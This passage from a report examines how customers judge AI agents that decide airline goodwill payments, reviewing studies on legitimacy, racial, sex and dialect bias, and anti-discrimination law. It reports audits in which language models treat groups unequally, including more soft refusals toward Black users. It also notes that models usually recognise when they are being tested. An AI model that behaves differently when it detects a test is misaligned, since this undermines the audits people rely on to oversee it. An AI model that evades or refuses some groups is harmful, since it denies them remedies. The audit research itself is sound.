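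The slider question is a rather blunt measure because respondents have to work out for themselves what "legitimate" means, and someone could give a low rating just because the result seemed unfair. Bankins and colleagues also asked how appropriate it was for a manager, or an algorithm, to make the decision, which comes closer to asking about the right to decide.

The psychologist Tom Tyler defined legitimacy as a quality that makes people feel obliged to obey an authority voluntarily. An airline offering a voucher doesn't require obedience, so the nearest equivalent is a passenger accepting its answer without demanding a manager, complaining to a regulator or switching to another airline. None of the studies below measured anything like that.

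### Being reduced to a number

Early research, reviewed in *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024), suggested that people were willing to give algorithms analytical tasks but reluctant to give them social ones. The review cites a 2018 study by Lee, which found that people considered algorithms less fair and trustworthy at "human" tasks because the algorithms seemed to lack intuition and subjective judgment. People accept algorithms more readily for mechanical tasks, which seem to depend more on data than on feeling.

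According to Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) showed that people find algorithms in personnel departments unfair and reductionist, meaning that the algorithms seem to reduce a person to a few numbers. This complaint resembles uniqueness neglect, but someone could believe that the software had every relevant fact and still dislike being reduced to numbers.

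Bankins and colleagues tested reactions to decisions about hiring, training, bonuses, work allocation, promotion and firing. Their final sample was 446 people in North America, who each read up to three short scenarios and imagined being the employee. In each scenario, a manager or an AI algorithm made the decision from the same kinds of data, and the outcome was good or bad for the employee.

| Average rating | Manager, good news | AI, good news | Manager, bad news | AI, bad news |
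|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respectful treatment (1–5) | 3.88 | 3.29 | 3.06 | 2.92 |
| Trust in the decider (1–5) | 3.78 | 3.31 | 2.98 | 2.72 |
| Appropriateness of the decider (1–7) | 5.49 | 4.41 | 4.55 | 3.54 |
| Feeling dehumanised (1–5) | 2.53 | 3.42 | 3.05 | 3.62 |

Managers did significantly better than AI in every comparison except respect after bad news. People felt more respected and trusting when an AI gave them good news than when a manager gave them bad news. However, they also felt more dehumanised when an algorithm promoted them than when a manager turned them down.

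The appropriateness ratings are the best evidence on legitimacy. Managers were rated more respectful than AI by 0.59 points after good news and by 0.14 after bad news, but the gap in appropriateness was about one point in both cases. So a bad result may stop people from seeing a manager as more respectful than an AI, but it doesn't make them more willing to let the AI decide.

Participants' comments help explain the ratings. One person turned down by the AI wrote, "I am just a number not a human to it". Others thought an algorithm could be neither respectful nor disrespectful, since it only follows its programming. This idea made up about 13% of the themes in comments about AI and 2–3% of those in comments about managers. Some of the middling scores for respect may therefore come from people who thought the question didn't apply.

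People also judged the same information differently depending on the result. Praise for the data behind the decision made up 26% of the themes after good news and 13% after bad news. Complaints that the data were wrong, irrelevant or incomplete rose from 5% to 12%. Ana may think the airline's form collected the right information if she receives $300, but that it left out something important if she receives $50.

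Bankins and colleagues found no significant differences between the six kinds of decision. This fits poorly with the theory that task type matters, since allocating work seems more mechanical than firing someone. But all six affected people's jobs, and every scenario included one subjective item, such as a contribution to team dynamics. A more mechanical decision might have produced a smaller gap.

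### How much importance and oversight matter

Waldman and Martin recruited two groups online to rate government decisions. One group of 294 people rated decisions made by a computer program, and the other group of 305 rated the same kinds of decisions made by people. Each person rated 30 short descriptions that varied in subject, data source and the share of decisions that turned out to be wrong.

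Programs lost legitimacy as decisions became more important. Their average rating was 2 for choosing which potholes to fix, −11 for deciding which health services a patient gets, and −13 for deciding which prisoners to release early. Waldman and Martin take this as support for their prediction that algorithms are less legitimate for important decisions. But their regression results show that decisions by people lost legitimacy too.

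| Decision | Fall in legitimacy compared with potholes, people deciding | Same fall, program deciding |
|---|---|---|
| School funding | 7.3 | 9.6 |
| Police patrols | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Health services | 12.0 | 13.3 |
| Parole | 9.8 | 13.6 |

The extra fall for programs was one to five points on a 200-point scale, so most of the effect of a decision's importance has little to do with algorithms. People may be harder to satisfy when a mistake could keep someone in prison.

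Each rise of ten percentage points in the error rate lowered legitimacy by 14.8 points when people decided and by 10.8 when a program did. An airline can't assume that customers will forgive an employee's errors more easily than a program's.

Oversight made a larger difference. Decisions by a program averaged 9 when the organisation hired a professional to oversee them, −4 when it only told citizens about the program, and −26 when it did neither. Decisions by people averaged −9. The overseen program scored higher than people alone, but the comparison is uneven. Respondents read that nobody oversaw the unsupervised programs, which probably made them suspicious, while the descriptions of human decisions didn't mention oversight.

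Adding an overseer also raised legitimacy by 19 points for parole but only 2 for potholes, compared with telling citizens about the program. If that pattern holds here, an employee's approval would add more legitimacy to Ana's $300 than to Chloe's $50.

The same two researchers, Martin and Waldman, got a different result for companies. They ran nine surveys, each with between 384 and 538 respondents, about online advertisements, music playlists, video removals, hiring and insurance claims. Human oversight never made a program's decisions seem significantly more legitimate than a notice that a program had decided. In one survey, it lowered their perceived legitimacy by 6.5 points. People may doubt that an overseer employed by the company will protect them from it.

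When the descriptions in these surveys included the same decisions, outcomes and inputs, the average rating was −17 for people and −21 for programs. Respondents rated decisions about hiring and insurance 26 points lower than those about advertisements and playlists when people decided, and 23 points lower when programs did. Again, a decision's importance did not lower ratings more for programs than for people.

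The inputs to the decision mattered far more. Programs received an average rating of 26 when the description included nothing unusual about their inputs, but −22 when raters learned that the day of the week had played a part. This information lowered ratings about as much when people made the decision. An AI agent whose offers depend on the wording of a complaint would have a similar problem if customers found out, and so would an employee who was more generous on Fridays.

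Insurance claims are the closest of these cases to customer remedies, but the description was loaded. In it, the program decided which claims to pay partly by how likely the policyholder was to fight. Many people would object to a human who did that. An airline that paid Ben more because he was likely to argue should expect the same objection, whether software or employees made the decision.

Limited recent evidence still favours people for decisions that call for judgment. *Legit or Not?*, a student thesis by Sanchez Velez (2025), reports an experiment with 164 people on decisions by Dutch local government. Participants considered algorithms less legitimate for complex tasks and when no human oversaw them. Esch and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jones-Jang and colleagues in which students tended to rate professors as fairer graders than AI. Grading and complex public decisions both leave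 room for judgment, so these results fit the older theory about human and mechanical tasks.

### When most people choose the algorithm

Chugunova and Luhan let the people affected by a decision choose who would make it. Their online experiment had 212 participants, nearly all students from the University of Hamburg's pool of volunteers. Most of them earned tokens from a coin toss, a counting task and a reasoning puzzle, which represented luck, effort and talent. The researchers then paired them, showed them what both had earned, and asked whether a person or an algorithm should redistribute the tokens between them. Participants did this six times with different partners, and the researchers paid real money for one round, chosen at random.

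The human decider was another participant, who was paid a flat €10 and told to be fair. The algorithm was based on a survey that asked 506 people how they would divide such earnings. For example, when only one player had earned tokens from effort, 76% of those surveyed would have let her keep them all, so the algorithm did so with a probability of 76%. The participants knew that the algorithm relied on a survey but not exactly how it worked.

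Participants chose the algorithm over a person 63–64% of the time. Redistribution is a moral decision with no objectively correct answer, so this is strong evidence against the view that people always want a human to use judgment. Participants who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were somewhat more likely to choose a person. They may have hoped a person would recognise what they had achieved, but the experiment didn't establish why.

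Afterwards, however, participants rated human decisions about a quarter of a point higher on seven-point scales for both satisfaction and fairness, once the researchers allowed for what the decider had done with the tokens. The fairness result is weak, because the fairness gap fell to 0.12 points and was no longer statistically significant in a larger analysis that included people who had no choice of decider. Getting the kind of decider they had chosen made no difference to people's ratings.

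Inconsistency affected fairness ratings much more than who made the decision. Participants tolerated decisions that departed from their own idea of fairness if those decisions followed some recognisable principle. They rated decisions that followed none 1.38 points lower for fairness, whether a person or the algorithm made them. The algorithm made such decisions 13% of the time, and people 3%, because the algorithm handled each type of earnings separately. It could split the rewards of effort equally but let one player keep the winnings from a coin toss, which is hard to defend on any principle.

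These extra lapses lowered the algorithm's average fairness rating by about

(0.13 − 0.03) × 1.38 ≈ 0.14 points,

on top of the gap of a quarter of a point. A company could remove that part of the disadvantage by making its software more coherent. For a remedy, that means applying one principle to the whole case. An AI agent that refused Chloe anything for her lost time but paid Ben for his would look unprincipled to anyone who saw both decisions.

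### When the decider makes no difference

Esch and colleagues found no preference between a lecturer and an AI as the decision-maker in real university courses. Their final sample was 329 students in 39 courses at the Catholic University of Eichstätt-Ingolstadt, over four semesters. Students ranked the topics they wanted for presentations or projects. In some courses they were told that the lecturer would allocate the topics, and in others that an AI would do it and the lecturer would have no say. The same simple matching algorithm actually made every allocation. Lecturers who were supposedly deciding paused for two or three minutes so that students would believe they were.

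Some students also heard that the process was fair. Their average fairness rating was 3.78 out of 5 when the AI decided and 3.79 when the lecturer did. Among students who heard nothing about fairness, the averages were 3.66 for the AI and 3.77 for the lecturer. The researchers used Bayes factors to compare how well two hypotheses predicted the data. The fairness results were about five times as likely if the decider had no effect as if it had one, and the trust results were nearly four times as likely.

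The only hint of a difference was in trust. Students who heard nothing about fairness rated lecturers 4.1 on average and the AI 3.7, while those who received the assurance of fairness rated the two almost equally. The analysis could not establish whether the assurance closed a gap or the pattern was due to chance.

Students who liked their topic rated everything much more highly, including the respect they had received. Esch and colleagues conclude that the outcome determines how people see the process. But students rated how favourable the outcome was in the same survey, so a student in a good mood could have given high marks throughout. The study is better evidence that the label "AI" makes little difference to a routine, low-stakes allocation. Sorting students by their stated preferences is also a very mechanical decision.

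### What could explain the conflicting results

One explanation is that people think differently before and after a decision. When they choose a decider, they don't know what they will get, so they may look for a sound procedure. Once they have the result, they may care more about what it suggests about the decider's intentions. Chugunova and Luhan's results fit this explanation better than the idea that some people like algorithms and others don't, because the same people chose the algorithm and then rated humans slightly higher.

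Participants in their experiment were also choosing between one stranger and the combined views of several hundred people, so they may have preferred the crowd regardless of what they thought of algorithms. The researchers found no link between participants' appetite for risk and their choice. This is evidence against a simple fear of getting an eccentric decider, but participants may still have preferred widely shared views. An airline's AI agent works from the airline's policy, so customers have less reason to think it represents the views of people like them.

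Whether people gain or lose helps explain how they rate AI and human deciders. In *Fairness Vs. Sociability*, a conference poster by Choi and Chao (2021), people reacted better to AI than to humans when the outcome was unfavourable, because the AI seemed fairer, and worse when it was favourable, because the AI seemed less sociable. Bankins and colleagues found a similar pattern for respect, except that after bad news AI matched humans rather than surpassing them. Chugunova and Luhan found a hint of the same pattern. Satisfaction was 0.37 points higher with human deciders among participants who didn't lose tokens and no higher among those who did, but this difference did not appear in their larger analysis. In the pooled customer-service experiments, the gap between people and machines also closed after unfavourable outcomes.

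This explanation fits legitimacy less well. If people judged who should decide mainly by the outcome, the gap between how appropriate they found managers and AI as decision-makers should have shrunk after bad news, but it didn't. An airline that looked only at satisfaction after refusals could wrongly conclude that customers had accepted its software's authority, when they had only stopped rating employees more favorably.

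People might also prefer an algorithm when they expect a human to be biased. In experiments on allocating scarce resources, people considered AI more impartial than humans but still preferred a human to decide. That preference reversed when the researchers drew attention to human bias. In Bankins and colleagues' study, people mentioned bias more often when commenting on managers than on AI, and some worried that managers would play favourites.

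Chugunova and Luhan tested this idea. Before the tasks, everyone picked one of two paintings. In some sessions the deciders and players could see one another's choices, so a decider could favour someone with the same taste. Showing the choices did not change how often people chose the algorithm, even when they stood to lose from favouritism. It lowered their ratings of fairness and satisfaction by about a third of a point, so they seem to have noticed the risk. But a shared taste in paintings is a much weaker reason to expect bias than a passenger has after watching a gate agent look after the frequent flyers first.

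### From jobs and public money to a $50 voucher

A flat $50 for a cancelled flight is more like allocating course topics than firing someone, because the stakes are low and the airline's rule leaves nothing to interpret. Passengers may complain about the amount, but these studies give little reason to expect many of them to object to software paying it. The sums in the redistribution experiment were also small, with participants earning €8.72 on average, but one player's gain came at the other's expense, whereas a larger payment to Ana takes nothing directly from Chloe.

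The airline also has a stronger claim to let software decide than a parole board does. A prisoner has rights at stake, and public money belongs to everyone, so citizens can reasonably ask who gave a program power over either. A goodwill payment is the airline's own money. That argument is weaker when the software judges the passenger as well as the payment. If it rates Ana's story about the funeral as doubtful, she may feel that only a person should judge her honesty.

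Participants in the personnel study compared an algorithm with their direct manager, who was involved in their daily work. Ana has never met the employee who would read her claim, and he may be following a script and have only three minutes to decide. Employees might therefore have a smaller advantage over an algorithm in customer service than managers had in that study. An airline could test this by asking passengers, after real decisions, who they think should have set the amount, and by recording how many challenge it.

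The $300 for Ana remains the hard case because someone has to decide how serious her loss was. The published list already counts a missed funeral as serious, so choosing the band is nearly mechanical, but choosing $300 over $200 or $400 still takes judgment. The airline has an employee approve that choice. The surveys had mixed results on whether oversight makes a program's decision more legitimate, and the ones about companies found no benefit, so the airline should keep the employee mainly to catch mistakes.

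## Unequal treatment by race, sex and language

An employee who reviews Ana's $300 before approving it can catch a misread date or an implausible reason. But the employee would have to compare many cases to tell whether the airline pays some groups of customers less than others.

A company can disadvantage a group through disparate treatment or disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, as an airline would if its agents offered smaller vouchers to customers with Korean names. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking rule leaves one protected group markedly worse off, even if nobody intended it.

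### A loyalty rule that never mentions race

Suppose an airline gives vouchers after a cancellation only to passengers with loyalty status. In one racial group 30% of passengers hold that status, and in another 12% do (both figures are invented). If the flight carried 100 passengers from each group, the first group would get 30 vouchers and the second 12. The second group receives vouchers at

12% / 30% = 0.4

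times the rate of the first, though nobody at the airline looked at race, and the software may not even have had that information.

In hiring, US guidance on employment tests would treat a ratio this low as a sign of adverse impact, because the guidance sets the threshold at four-fifths of the highest group's selection rate. The guidance does not govern vouchers, and even in employment the threshold is only a rule of thumb. Priest notes that smaller differences may also count as adverse impact and that critics have objected to using the rule as a general test of fairness.

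The ratio also depends on whether the airline compares how often each group is paid or how much. If it paid every passenger $50 and added $100 for those with status, everyone in both groups would be paid, so an audit that counted only payments would give a ratio of 1. But the average payment would be $80 in the first group and $62 in the second, for a ratio of 0.78.

People who favour rewarding valuable customers can reply that Ben earned his status by flying, whatever his race. This is a good answer to a charge of disparate treatment, but a weaker one to a charge of disparate impact if one group flies less because it has lower incomes or fewer jobs with paid business travel. A score that predicts future spending could have the same effect even if it doesn't use loyalty status as an input.

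### How employees use their discretion

To judge whether software makes discrimination worse, we need to know how employees treat customers when no rule applies. Gunarathne, Rui and Seidmann studied this in *Racial Bias in Customer Service* by analysing more than 57,000 complaints that customers tweeted at major US airlines. They used facial recognition software to classify customers' race from their profile pictures.

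*Racial bias in customer service* (Rui, 2024) reports that airlines answered 49.5% of complaints from White customers, 50.1% from Asian customers and 44.8% from Black customers. Without adjusting for other differences, Black customers were about 10% less likely than White customers to get an answer. *Racial discrimination of airline customers on Twitter* (Mantica) reports that Black customers were 12% less likely to get a reply than similar White customers, while Asian and Hispanic customers were as likely to get one as similar White customers.

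The gap disappeared when the profile picture did not reveal the customer's race. This suggests that employees were reacting to the picture rather than to another difference between the groups, such as how people wrote. The researchers recommend hiding profile pictures from employees who answer complaints. A reply is not itself a remedy, but customers are unlikely to get a remedy if the airline ignores them.

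Names can have a similar effect. Sovern, in *Report that Racial Bias Widespread in Customer Service*, quotes researchers who emailed about 6,000 US hotels from 12 fictitious accounts to ask for restaurant recommendations. Whether hotels replied depended on the race that the sender's name suggested. A guest who gets no reply will usually assume that the hotel was busy. In Behavioral Scientist's *Racism in Customer Service*, the researchers add that such discrimination is often subtle and hard to detect.

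The field experiment closest to a discretionary remedy took place on buses in Queensland, Australia. In *The Colour of a Free Ride*, Mujcic and Frijters (2021) sent test customers onto buses with an empty travel card. Each tester scanned the card, which set off a red light and a loud sound, then told the driver they had no money but needed to reach a stop about two kilometres away (Mujcic and Frijters, *Still Not Allowed on the Bus*, working paper, 2013). The fare was A$4.50. Company rules discouraged free rides, but drivers granted them in almost 65% of 1,552 attempts.

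| Tester | Share allowed to ride free |
|---|---|
| Asian | 73% |
| White | 72% |
| Indian | 51% |
| Black | 36% |
| White, in army uniform | 97% |
| Black, in army uniform | 77% |

Black testers got the favour half as often as White testers. Black testers in business clothes got it about as often as White testers in casual clothes.

The working paper found that drivers were more generous to people of their own ethnicity. According to Warwick Business School's *White passengers more likely to get a free ride, research shows*, the published version found no evidence of this, and the bias against Black testers appeared regardless of the driver's race. The published version deserves more weight, so an airline can't assume that a diverse staff will solve the problem.

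The researchers also showed drivers photographs of the testers and asked whether they would give them a free ride. For the Black testers, 86% said yes, more than double the share of Black testers who got one. So asking employees is a poor way to find out whether they treat customers equally.

The bus drivers had a few seconds to decide and nobody reviewed their decisions, whereas an employee who reads a written claim has more time and may never see the customer. An airline therefore cannot use these studies to estimate the size of its own gap, but they show that large gaps can arise when employees hand out small favours at will.

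### What audits of language models find

Even without a photograph, an AI agent usually has the customer's name and always has a sample of how they write. Most audits that change only such details concern jobs, loans or advice. The best-known early example, described in Stanford HAI's *Why Large Language Models Like ChatGPT Treat Black- and White-Sounding Names Differently*, included questions about how much to offer a seller. In one scenario, the model suggested offering $150 to a seller with a White-sounding name and $75 to one with a Black-sounding name. The gap was smaller for cars.

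Later audits disagree about who benefits. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o with yes-or-no requests in English and Dutch. When a request stated the person's background, both models favoured younger people, women and African Americans. Knowledge at Wharton describes a hiring audit in which models rated women and people of colour above White men with identical qualifications. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* summarises other research in which models favoured White applicants over Hispanic applicants, or favoured names that sounded White and female.

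Vohra and Ravikiran found no reliable effect of names. They planned 36 comparisons across 40,726 requests to five models, and none remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Their method did detect disparities of known size that they had planted to check it, which makes the null result more convincing. But they also showed that models usually recognise such tests, so ordinary customers could still get different treatment.

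Telling a model to ignore race may not prevent unequal treatment. *AgentFairBench* (2026) cites work by Karvonen and Marks in which instructions against bias reduced hiring disparities in simple tests but stopped working once the researchers added realistic detail. *AgentFairBench* also measures whether an agent's requests for information vary with the applicant. That would be worth checking for remedies even if the final amounts were equal, because an agent that accepted one passenger's word about a funeral but asked another for a death certificate would be treating them differently.

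Research on sex bias has examined negotiation, which resembles asking for a remedy. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) tested four language models with 80,000 queries, holding qualifications and occupation constant while names and pronouns indicated a man or a woman. The bias in its title refers to how the models advise people to negotiate. If Chloe asked a personal AI assistant whether to complain and it advised her to be more accommodating than it would advise Ben to be, she could get less money even if the airline's own agent was impartial.

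The best evidence on remedies themselves is still Priest's audit of writing styles, in which older, college-educated and higher-status styles did slightly better. The gaps were at most half a percentage point, but in a system that pays 9% of complaints, a gap that size means one group gets paid about 6% less often than the other. Few people would notice this, but it could affect thousands of customers at a large bank.

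Most of the education and status gaps for GPT-4o mini were associated with vocabulary, grammar and politeness, which should not affect a remedy. Someone writing in a second language might be treated worse for the same reason. But Priest did not vary race, sex or language, and all the complaints were in English. None of the audits described here varied those characteristics and measured how much goodwill compensation a customer received, so it is still unknown whether AI agents discriminate in this way.

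### When the agent works less well for some customers

An agent can also disadvantage a group by misunderstanding its members more often. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had real people do retail tasks from τ-bench, such as returning an order, by chatting with a GPT-4o agent. The US participants were either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American English. Each person attempted four tasks, and the researchers recorded how often the agent completed them correctly.

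| Age | Standard American English | African American English |
|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% |
| All | 50.6% | 39.4% |

The agent's overall success rate with speakers of African American English was 0.78 times its rate with the other group. The difference remained significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The figure for the oldest speakers of African American English is less certain because it comes from only 22 people.

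The study can't separate dialect from race, since one group was entirely White and the other entirely Black. It also doesn't show whether the agent misread some messages or the two groups approached the tasks differently. GPT-4o is an old model now, and newer agents complete far more of these tasks. Still, it makes little difference to a customer who doesn't get her refund whether the agent judged her undeserving or failed to understand her.

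This finding exposes a weakness in the usual tests of customer-service agents, in which a language model plays the customer. Seshadri and colleagues compared success rates for simulated and real customers at each level of difficulty. On average, the two rates differed by 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and by 20.3 for speakers of African American English. A company that tested its agent only on simulated customers could miss the problem. Its figures would also be least reliable for the customers it served worst.

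A customer can also fail to get a remedy without being clearly refused. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) looked for soft refusals, or conversational evasions, in the answers of Google's Gemma-3 model. Soft refusals made up 28.6% of answers when the user's profile stated that the person was Black, and 20.0% when it stated that the person was White. The whole dataset contained just 38 outright refusals, so a company that counted only those would have concluded that the model was fair. Writing in dialect without stating a race did not trigger the evasions.

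There is less evidence on differences between languages. In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (2026), models played both buyer and seller. On a scale based on the two sides' target prices, the average agreed price with the Qwen model was 0.58 in English and 0.39 in Korean. The drop was somewhat larger with Google's Gemini. These averages cover only negotiations that ended in agreement, and the Qwen comparison has no reported margin of error. A lower price benefits the buyer, so the result doesn't show that Korean speakers would get worse remedies. But it does give an airline reason to test its agent on the same cases in every language it offers.

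*Beyond the Binary Gender Bias in LLM Evaluated Insurance Claims* (2026) argues that a biased model is more dangerous than a biased claims adjuster because the model applies its bias to every claim, while an adjuster affects only a limited number of people. This is true if the bias is stable and one model handles all the cases. But that uniformity also makes the bias easier to find and correct, because a company can rerun a thousand cases through its software overnight, which it can't do with its staff.

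### Less outrage when software discriminates

Customers seem to mind discrimination less when software is responsible. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues ran eight studies on hiring in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. In one, 770 Americans read about a technology company that hired almost no women because women got lower ratings in the first stage of its hiring process. Half were told that an algorithm gave the ratings, and half that a human resources specialist did. On a scale from 0 to 100, average outrage was 61 for the algorithm and 73 for the specialist.

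The difference in outrage seemed to come from perceived motive. Participants rated the algorithm as less prejudiced than the specialist (59 versus 75). Once the researchers controlled for this rating, outrage no longer depended on whether the algorithm or the specialist had discriminated. Five further studies, covering race, age and sex, found the same pattern.

In another study, before participants heard about any discrimination, they were more outraged at a company that screened applicants with an algorithm (24) than at one that used a person (11). Afterwards, outrage rose to 65 at the company using an algorithm and 60 at the one using a person, and the difference was no longer significant. The discrimination added less outrage when an algorithm was responsible, but final outrage was no lower because people had disliked the company's use of an algorithm from the start. An airline whose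 customers are already used to software might not face that initial disapproval.

Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms, those who considered themselves well informed about AI were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, while those who considered themselves least informed showed no difference. In another study, participants gave a company less credit for improving gender equality when an algorithm was responsible than when a person was.

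Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021) found that people were less likely to see a racial or gender disparity as bias when an algorithm produced it. They suggest this is because people believe algorithms ignore individual characteristics and apply the same rules to everyone. The same belief could make Ana doubt that software will understand about the funeral, an example of uniqueness neglect, but also make her confident that it won't discriminate against her. Members of stigmatised groups shared this confidence, and it made people less willing to act against outcomes that might be discriminatory.

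The evidence is mixed. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), a conference poster, reports four studies with 1,252 people in which participants saw sexism as a stronger motive for an algorithm than for a human who did the same thing. *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023) found that people judged an algorithm's risk assessments less fair than human ones that were equally accurate and equally biased. In *Consumer Responses to Algorithmic Decisions* (Demirdag, 2022), consumers considered algorithms less biased than people but trusted them less. An airline therefore can't count on customers seeing its software as fair, and if they do see it as impartial, that is poor evidence that it is.

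### The reason a company gives

Most participants in Bigman and colleagues' studies judged what had happened to someone else. In *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, Sarial-Abi and Giannetti (2026) instead asked participants how they felt about companies whose algorithms had discriminated against the participants' own group. In each of three experiments, some participants also learned why the algorithm had discriminated. The averages below are on scales from 1 to 7, and higher numbers mean a more favourable view of the organisation.

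| Participants and case | Reason given | With this reason | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 366 African Americans, hospital face recognition | Unrepresentative training data | 3.24 | 4.04 |
| 380 African Americans, car insurance prices | A proxy for race | 1.81 | 2.34 |
| 422 women, online course offers | Statistics about the group | 4.66 | 4.11 |

A proxy is a feature, such as a postcode, that stands in for a protected characteristic. People reacted worse when told that the algorithm had used a proxy or unrepresentative data, and better when told that it had relied on statistics. The researchers suggest that the first two explanations make the algorithm seem to sort people into social groups as a human would, while statistics seem objective. All the participants judged algorithms, so the experiments do not show whether they would have been angrier at a person.

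An airline could explain its loyalty rule by saying that passengers with status are more likely to fly again, which sounds like a statistical fact, while a critic could say that status acts as a proxy for race. Customers might react differently to the two descriptions, but under both, the second group would receive 0.4 times as many vouchers as the first. A company could therefore improve perceived fairness by testing several explanations and publishing the one customers liked best, without increasing anyone's compensation.

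### Why customers may not notice

A passenger who gets no voucher rarely knows what other passengers received, let alone how often each racial group gets one. In the loyalty example, 70% of the better-off group also get nothing, so a single refusal looks ordinary. Passengers at the gate could compare offers, but a few conversations would reveal little about the overall pattern.

The gap between White and Black bus passengers was so large that an experiment with about 26 testers in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a difference of half a percentage point in a system that pays 9% of complaints, researchers would need about 51,000 cases in each group. A large company may have that many cases, but an individual customer or even a consumer organisation almost certainly doesn't.

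Satisfaction surveys can hide unequal treatment. People from ethnic minorities tend to rate poor service less negatively than White people do, according to researchers quoted in InfoNegocios Miami's *People of color get so used to discrimination in stores*. An airline could therefore serve Black customers worse than White customers and still receive similar ratings from both. People may also judge AI less harshly than a human when it turns them down. *For Me or Against Me?* reports that people considered unfavourable decisions about themselves fairer, and reacted less negatively, when AI made them than when a human did.

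If software discriminates but customers think it is impartial, fewer of them may complain. The company would then have fewer complaints to investigate and might take this as evidence that its system is fair. Perceived fairness matters in its own right, but it can't replace measuring what each group of customers received.

Comparing outcomes by race is difficult because most airlines don't record passengers' race, and data-protection law may restrict how they collect or infer it. Without those records, airlines can still rerun cases with only the name, dialect or language changed and see whether the decision changes. But Ben would get the same voucher under any name, so a rerun can't show that fewer people in one group hold his status. To find that out, the airline needs group data, perhaps from a voluntary survey of a sample of passengers.

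### Which laws reach a goodwill payment

A company may not choose who receives compensation by race, even when it doesn't have to compensate anyone. In the United States, the main general law is 42 U.S.C. § 1981, which gives everyone the same right to make and enforce contracts that White citizens have, including the right to a contract's benefits and privileges. A voucher for someone who has already bought a ticket could well count as such a benefit, though an airline might argue that a gift it never promised falls outside the contract.

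Section 1981 covers race, including ancestry and ethnic characteristics, but not sex. It prohibits only intentional discrimination, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that a plaintiff must show that she would have been treated differently but for her race. A loyalty rule that produced a ratio of 0.4 would not by itself break this law. The plaintiff would have to show that the airline adopted or used the rule because of race.

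Proving intent is harder when software makes the decision. Participants in Bigman and colleagues' experiments were less likely to find the company legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had. A court would look for the intentions of the people who wrote the policy or chose to keep using the software. A written instruction to favour one race would be easy to condemn, but a tendency the model learned from its training data might leave no such evidence.

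Other US laws fill some of the gaps. A federal statute, 49 U.S.C. § 40127, forbids airlines to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, religion, sex or ancestry. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act covers businesses generally, and its protected characteristics include sex and primary language, although claims under it usually also require intentional discrimination.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars discrimination by race, sex, national origin, age and several other characteristics in every aspect of a credit transaction. It would probably apply when a bank waives a credit card late fee as a goodwill gesture. An airline's "travel credit" would not normally count as credit under the Act, because the airline isn't letting the passenger borrow money or postpone a payment.

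US regulators long held that this Act also prohibits unjustified disparate impact. *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* describes an order in which President Biden directed agencies to combat algorithmic discrimination. But in April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, and that November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its rules under the Act. A lender should check which version of those rules is in force. An executive order can't repeal a statute, and states can enforce their own laws.

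This change matters less for most vouchers than it might seem, because § 1981 never covered disparate impact. An airline's loyalty rule is as hard to challenge under that law now as it was before 2025.

British and European law goes further. The UK's Equality Act 2010 applies to anyone who provides a service to the public, whether or not customers pay for it. It prohibits both direct discrimination (roughly, disparate treatment) and indirect discrimination (similar to disparate impact). If a neutral rule puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, the company must show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. EU directives require similar protection in goods and services for race and ethnic origin (2000/43/EC) and for sex (2004/113/EC).

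Under these laws, nobody has to prove that the airline meant to disadvantage the second group. The airline could say that it wants to reward loyalty, which is probably a legitimate aim. It would find it harder to explain why it must do so through vouchers for cancelled flights when it could offer upgrades and extra miles. A ratio of 0.4 would be evidence of a disadvantage, but it would not automatically prove that the rule is unlawful, because the laws set no fixed threshold.

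Language is not a separate protected characteristic in the Equality Act or the two directives, but a language rule can disadvantage people of a particular national or ethnic origin. The airline's published bands could do this by accident. If the airline sent its hardship form only in English, passengers who read English poorly would be less likely to report a missed funeral and more likely to end up with $50. If it accepted only a printed funeral notice as proof, it could also shut out families whose communities announce deaths by phone or at a place of worship. The airline could fix both problems cheaply by translating the form and accepting other evidence, so it would be hard to defend leaving them in place.

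## Whether explanation, appeal and access to a person restore fairness

Suppose the airline's AI agent misreads the date on Ana's funeral notice and leaves her with the basic $50. The airline could explain the decision to her, let her appeal, or let her talk to a person. An explanation may show her the mistake but can't correct it. An appeal can correct it if whoever hears it can change the amount. A person on the phone might explain the mistake and correct it, or might only sympathise.

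These safeguards depend on one another. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 passengers get too little because of a mistake. Half of them notice, 40% of those appeal, and reviewers correct 80% of the cases they see. Then

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16,

so only 16 of the 100 end up with the right amount. If clearer explanations meant that 80% noticed, the figure would rise to about 26. If the reviewers could not change the amount, it would be zero, however good the explanations were. Perceived fairness may turn out differently, because customers can feel better treated without getting another dollar.

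### What explanations change

In the first part of her dissertation, Demirdag reports five studies with 2,535 people. Consumers saw algorithms as less transparent than people, so they trusted algorithms less and were less satisfied with algorithmic decisions. Giving consumers access to the information behind a particular decision made the algorithm seem more transparent and raised trust and satisfaction.

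For Ana, this kind of explanation would list the length of her delay, the notice she sent and the date the agent read on that notice. But Demirdag measured transparency, trust and satisfaction, not fairness. Demirdag also studied decisions that algorithms made on consumers' behalf, not software refusing them money.

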